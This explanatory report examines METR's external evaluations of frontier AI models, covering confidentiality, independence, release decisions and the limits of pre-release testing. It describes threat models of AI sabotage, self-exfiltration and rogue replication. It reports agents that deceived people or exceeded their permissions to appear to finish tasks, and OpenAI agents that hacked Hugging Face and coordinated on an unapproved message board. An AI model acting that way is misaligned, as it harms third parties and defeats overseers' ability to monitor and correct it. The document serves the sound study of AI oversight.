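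| Scores of an early checkpoint | A version the public never receives | No |
| Search for sandbagging in reasoning traces | Raw traces, which ChatGPT users see only as summaries | No |
| Check that the score isn't far too low | OpenAI's answers about training and internal tools | No |
| Conclusion about catastrophic risk | Some or all of the above | Only if it depends on public information alone |

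METR had little confidential information to support its conclusions about o1, but it could have repeated most of the test on the released version and published the results without anyone's permission.

METR made a much stronger case about GPT-5, but it relied on non-public reasoning traces and answers from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had more power to block the most useful conclusions than METR's other conclusions.

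METR didn't have this problem with its reports on the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, because the companies weren't involved. METR could publish whatever it liked, but it couldn't ask the developers whether they had trained the models to hide their reasoning.

A contract could let OpenAI protect its secrets while guaranteeing METR the right to publish its overall conclusion and say how much evidence OpenAI had removed. Readers would still have to trust METR about the missing evidence, but they would know that OpenAI couldn't suppress a warning.

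### Does METR depend on OpenAI's money?

OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. METR declines payment but accepts "significant free tokens" from AI companies. These tokens count as compensation by OpenAI's definition, which includes credits for using its models.

By a rough calculation, METR could afford to pay for the tokens in a single evaluation. It checked 385 attempts by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for cheating and allowed up to 32 million tokens for each. If every attempt had used its full allowance, the total would have been about 12 billion tokens, which would cost about $60,000 at a hypothetical price of $5 per million. METR received about $17 million from its first large grant alone. Its wider research may use far more tokens, but money is probably not OpenAI's main source of influence over METR.

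OpenAI's control over access matters more than payment, because even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants to test the next model.

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly paid, as part of building a field modelled on larger, established industries. Payment would make it easier for new evaluators to enter the field without first finding wealthy donors. It would also give evaluators a financial reason to please the companies they evaluate, unless the money came from a shared fund or a government.

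### What do METR's critics say?

Some critics think METR is too close to the industry to be independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants.

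Gyges was writing about Anthropic, but his point about authority applies equally to OpenAI, which gave METR access voluntarily and could stop doing so.

Others object to the people and organisations METR is connected to. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the work on AI safety. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a group of organisations with overlapping staff, boards and funders. One of its examples is a METR board member who was previously a founding advisor at Transluce, another evaluator.

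The AI Evaluator Forum, to which METR belongs, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers, and that the standard can't deal with the promise of future access. In his hypothetical example, the company being evaluated offers the evaluator a well-paid job during the evaluation. The evaluator fears that if he writes a critical report, he will get neither the job nor another invitation to evaluate, so he writes a favourable one.

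These are good reasons to worry about METR's incentives, but incentives alone can't show that METR softened a particular finding. Better evidence comes from the Frontier Risk Report, where METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment.

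Leaving out a poorly supported claim is ordinary caution, but an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back may affect which claims it considers poorly supported. One reader commented that METR needs its relationship with the companies more than they need its evaluations.

METR stood by its conclusions despite these pressures, and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors and the public. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it can't remove. METR now describes its partnerships as a way to understand models and to try out arrangements for outside evaluation.

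METR has also published findings that OpenAI can't have welcomed, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate of cheating. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. It is weaker evidence about borderline judgments, where the effect of any wish to keep its relationship with OpenAI would be hardest to notice.

### Could METR's findings have stopped a release?

METR could have affected a release only by persuading OpenAI. METR wrote that there was no formal expectation that its work on the GPT-4 test would inform deployment decisions. OpenAI now says that outside assessments do help inform these decisions, and it gave a similar account of its model review process for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. But a company can consider a finding carefully and still release the model.

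OpenAI has a rule that can delay a release. In 2024, it said it would not release a model it rated above medium risk until safeguards lowered the rating to medium or below. A revised Preparedness Framework, first used for o3, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous capabilities. An alarming METR report would therefore have had the most effect if it had convinced OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that a model had crossed a threshold.

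In its system cards up to o3, OpenAI put METR's results in a section on outside testing, separate from its own Preparedness evaluations. OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the Preparedness evaluations before deciding that o3 was below the High threshold, but it didn't say whether the group had considered METR's results.

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI put METR's findings in the Preparedness chapter, alongside its own tests of whether the model could improve AI systems. This suggests that METR's work had become more relevant to the decision, though placement is weak evidence of this. Three months later, OpenAI still described outside evaluations, including METR's time horizon measurement, as a supplement to its Preparedness evaluations.

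METR's concerns also only partly match OpenAI's thresholds. The revised framework tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's question about speeding up AI research falls under self-improvement. Rogue replication has no tracked category of its own, and OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research category, meaning it needs more study before it can be tracked. If METR had found that GPT-5 could survive independently on the internet, the finding would have been harder to match to one of OpenAI's rules.

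OpenAI can release a model that crosses the High threshold if the model has enough safeguards. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. It added safeguards, decided for itself through its Safety Advisory Group that they were sufficient, and released the model.

By June 2026, METR had directly addressed one of OpenAI's thresholds, concluding that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI can use a conclusion about its own threshold more easily than a time horizon, and outsiders could more easily notice if OpenAI disagreed with it.

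None of METR's five reports concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows how OpenAI would have responded to one that did. In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI gave an example of outside reviewers changing its methods for gpt-oss, but no example of a METR finding changing a release.

If OpenAI had rejected such a warning, METR's main remaining option would have been to tell the public, and OpenAI could have blocked any part of the warning that relied on secret information. METR could have repeated its tests on the released model and published those results freely, but by then people would already have been using the model.

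## Does a test just before release come too late?

A test just before release comes too late for most of the dangers METR studies. A model can speed up a company's research, sabotage it or escape human control as soon as the company starts using it, which may be weeks or months before the public can. Such a test is better timed to prevent misuse by the public. METR has argued since January 2025 that companies should look for danger earlier. In 2026 it began reviewing the models that companies use internally, though it still tests some models just before release.

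### What can go wrong before release?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* came out on 17 January 2025, two weeks before METR's report on o1. It argued that a company can endanger the public just by having or using a powerful AI model, even before releasing it. METR compared pre-release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which come early enough because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. METR thought powerful AI models called for precautions like those researchers take with dangerous pathogens, which begin long before anyone puts the research to use.

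Someone could steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run a copy without the company's safeguards. Employees could misuse the model without the public knowing it existed. The model could also pursue aims that nobody intended. Working as an agent inside the company, it might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it.

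Theft is the hardest of these risks to deal with afterwards. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop internal misuse by no longer using it. But a thief could still take the stored weights, so METR considered training a model much less reversible than releasing it.

The three threats METR considered for GPT-5 can all begin before release. A model that makes AI researchers ten times as fast does so inside the company, even if it is never released. Sabotage of later AI systems would happen there too. Rogue replication could also start inside the company, although release would create more opportunities because many more people would be running the model.

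*When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that companies often use new models to advance their own AI research before releasing them. In a November 2025 forecast, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had a model as capable as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 60 days before that model's release. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about two weeks before release. OpenAI could therefore have been using an equally capable model for about six weeks before METR's test began.

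METR's argument in January 2025 was mostly about what might happen, but an incident in July 2026 gave it much stronger support. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it didn't intend to release. A test tied to a release would never have covered that model, however much time METR had.

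In OpenAI's system cards for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, METR also warned about the limits of testing so late. OpenAI deserves some credit for printing these warnings alongside the results.

### Why test at release anyway?

METR didn't want companies to stop testing before release. It called such tests probably necessary, but not enough to ensure safety on their own.

Before release, a model's users are mostly the company's staff and a few invited testers. Afterwards they may include criminals, and people who will spend months looking for ways around the safeguards. METR agreed that testing before release can prevent customers from using a model for cybercrime and keep knowledge about weapons of mass destruction from spreading widely. This kind of harm can't begin until customers have access, so a test shortly before release is early enough if the company has time to act on the results.

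A test before release matters even more if the company plans to let people download the model's weights. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the days before the release of a model like gpt-oss are the last chance to prevent public misuse.

A release also sets a clear deadline for the evidence, and anyone can see whether a safety report came out before it. Internal use has no obvious starting date, because a few researchers may try a checkpoint, then a whole team, then the rest of the company. METR recommended testing before "widespread internal usage", but a company could disagree about when that begins. A fixed launch date can put testers under pressure, though, as some of o3's testers complained.

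Finally, tests at release have produced public reports. METR's five reports on OpenAI's models from o1-preview to GPT-5 cover models that outsiders could soon use. Other researchers could therefore repeat much of the work and find mistakes in it, which they can't do with a model that stays inside a company.

The table shows how well this timing suits different dangers.

| Danger | When it can begin | What a test just before release can do |
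|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | At release | Give the company a chance to add safeguards or hold the model back |
| People misuse weights they have downloaded | At release | The same, but the company can't reverse a mistake |
| Someone steals the weights | During training | Show that the company needs better security from now on |
| Employees misuse the model | When internal use begins | Nothing about misuse that has already happened |
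| An agent sabotages work or escapes | During training or internal use | Warn the company about continuing to use the model |
| The model greatly speeds up AI research | When the company's researchers begin using it | Measure the ability after it may already have had an effect |

Even a late result has some value for the last four dangers, because the company usually keeps using the model and building on it. A test of o3, for example, could help OpenAI decide what precautions to take with o3's successor.

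### What did METR propose?

In January 2025, METR recommended that companies test models at least before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to avoid building a model that their safeguards couldn't handle. For forecasting, METR pointed to research on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from patterns in other models' results.

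Testing during training gives a company more time to respond, but the results go out of date sooner. An early checkpoint may be much weaker than the finished model, as OpenAI's hacking tests of o1-preview showed even over a short period. A company would therefore need to test several checkpoints, which would take more of the evaluators' time.

Some of the dangers require measures other than testing. METR wanted companies to secure a model's weights before developing more powerful models, and to monitor how employees and agents used models internally. It also wanted them to publish their rules for deciding when to build a stronger model, and to protect whistleblowers much better, so that outsiders could find out whether companies were following their rules.

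METR acknowledged that openness can conflict with security, since thieves are less likely to look for a model they haven't heard of. It compared responsible disclosure to how security researchers handle a newly discovered software flaw, which they may not announce straight away. But it thought the public had a right to know roughly what companies had built. If people know that a private model can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened, they can be more sceptical of the images they see.

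With GPT-5, METR tried another remedy by extending its conclusions to slightly stronger successors. This gives a company some evidence about its next model before anyone starts using it. METR relied on its GPT-5 conclusions when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But this approach works only while models are far from dangerous, because if a model is already close to the limit, even a slightly stronger successor could exceed it.

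The most ambitious remedy was to organise evaluations around companies rather than individual models. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR announced a plan to assess each AI company periodically and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Such a review can cover every model a company is using on a given date, including prototypes it never intends to release.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

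METR carried out the first of these reviews in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm there. It says the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how they used the models.

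Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's announcements, says METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means, or what they could do, using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. In one benchmark, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Agents completed some of these tasks that would take a person weeks. They did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgment or an understanding of an opponent.

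To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private records and its own tests. It found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to benchmarks meant to measure how inclined a model is to misbehave.

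METR assessed opportunity by examining whether the companies' safeguards would stop an agent that tried to cause harm. The companies shared design information showing that their most capable models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitoring that reasoning would probably work. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring.

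METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, but couldn't sustain this on a large scale against a company determined to stop them. It expected sustained, large-scale operation to become more plausible within months.

METR gave each company a private report on its own models, and the company then chose which of its confidential information could appear in the public report. METR says the project's access and breadth let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is an advance on the GPT-5 test, which covered one model from one company.

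But some of the old weaknesses remained. METR still relied partly on the companies' own statements, including one that they hadn't deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look legible. The report also appeared at least seven weeks after the period it covered.

A periodic review can also become outdated before the next one. If METR reviewed a company every six months, agents' time horizons would grow by a factor of about 2.6 between reviews, based on its estimate of one doubling every 131 days. METR would therefore need to leave a margin for later models, as it did with GPT-5.

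A more basic difficulty, Cotra (2026) writes in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for telling whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may just have taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies have made claims precise enough to audit. On this view, reviewing internal models gives METR better evidence at a better time, but interpreting it still takes a lot of judgment.

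### How does METR work now?

METR now proposes that companies work with it on three questions:

- What do incidents inside the company reveal about its models, and could training be hiding evidence of worse behaviour?
- Could the company's internal agents get away with causing serious harm?
- How much is AI speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities?

None of these questions depends on a release date, and METR has done some work on all three. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. On the second question, METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, after the similar exercise at Anthropic.

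METR's most detailed work on the third question is its assessment of Anthropic, which took 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR studied performance data for released and unreleased models, along with figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

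METR has continued to test models just before release. In June 2026, it focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do rather than how the model was inclined to behave, because METR thought models' limited abilities were still the more important barrier to a catastrophe. It expected their inclinations to matter more as their abilities grew.

In September METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days and used five tasks, including a version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. The second question covers the period before release, and METR had criticised tests like this one for missing that period.

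The results show how much more METR can learn from inside a company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the company's internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

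But METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR drew partly on private data that it could not have obtained from ten days of API access to a single model, and it published the review almost four months after that date.
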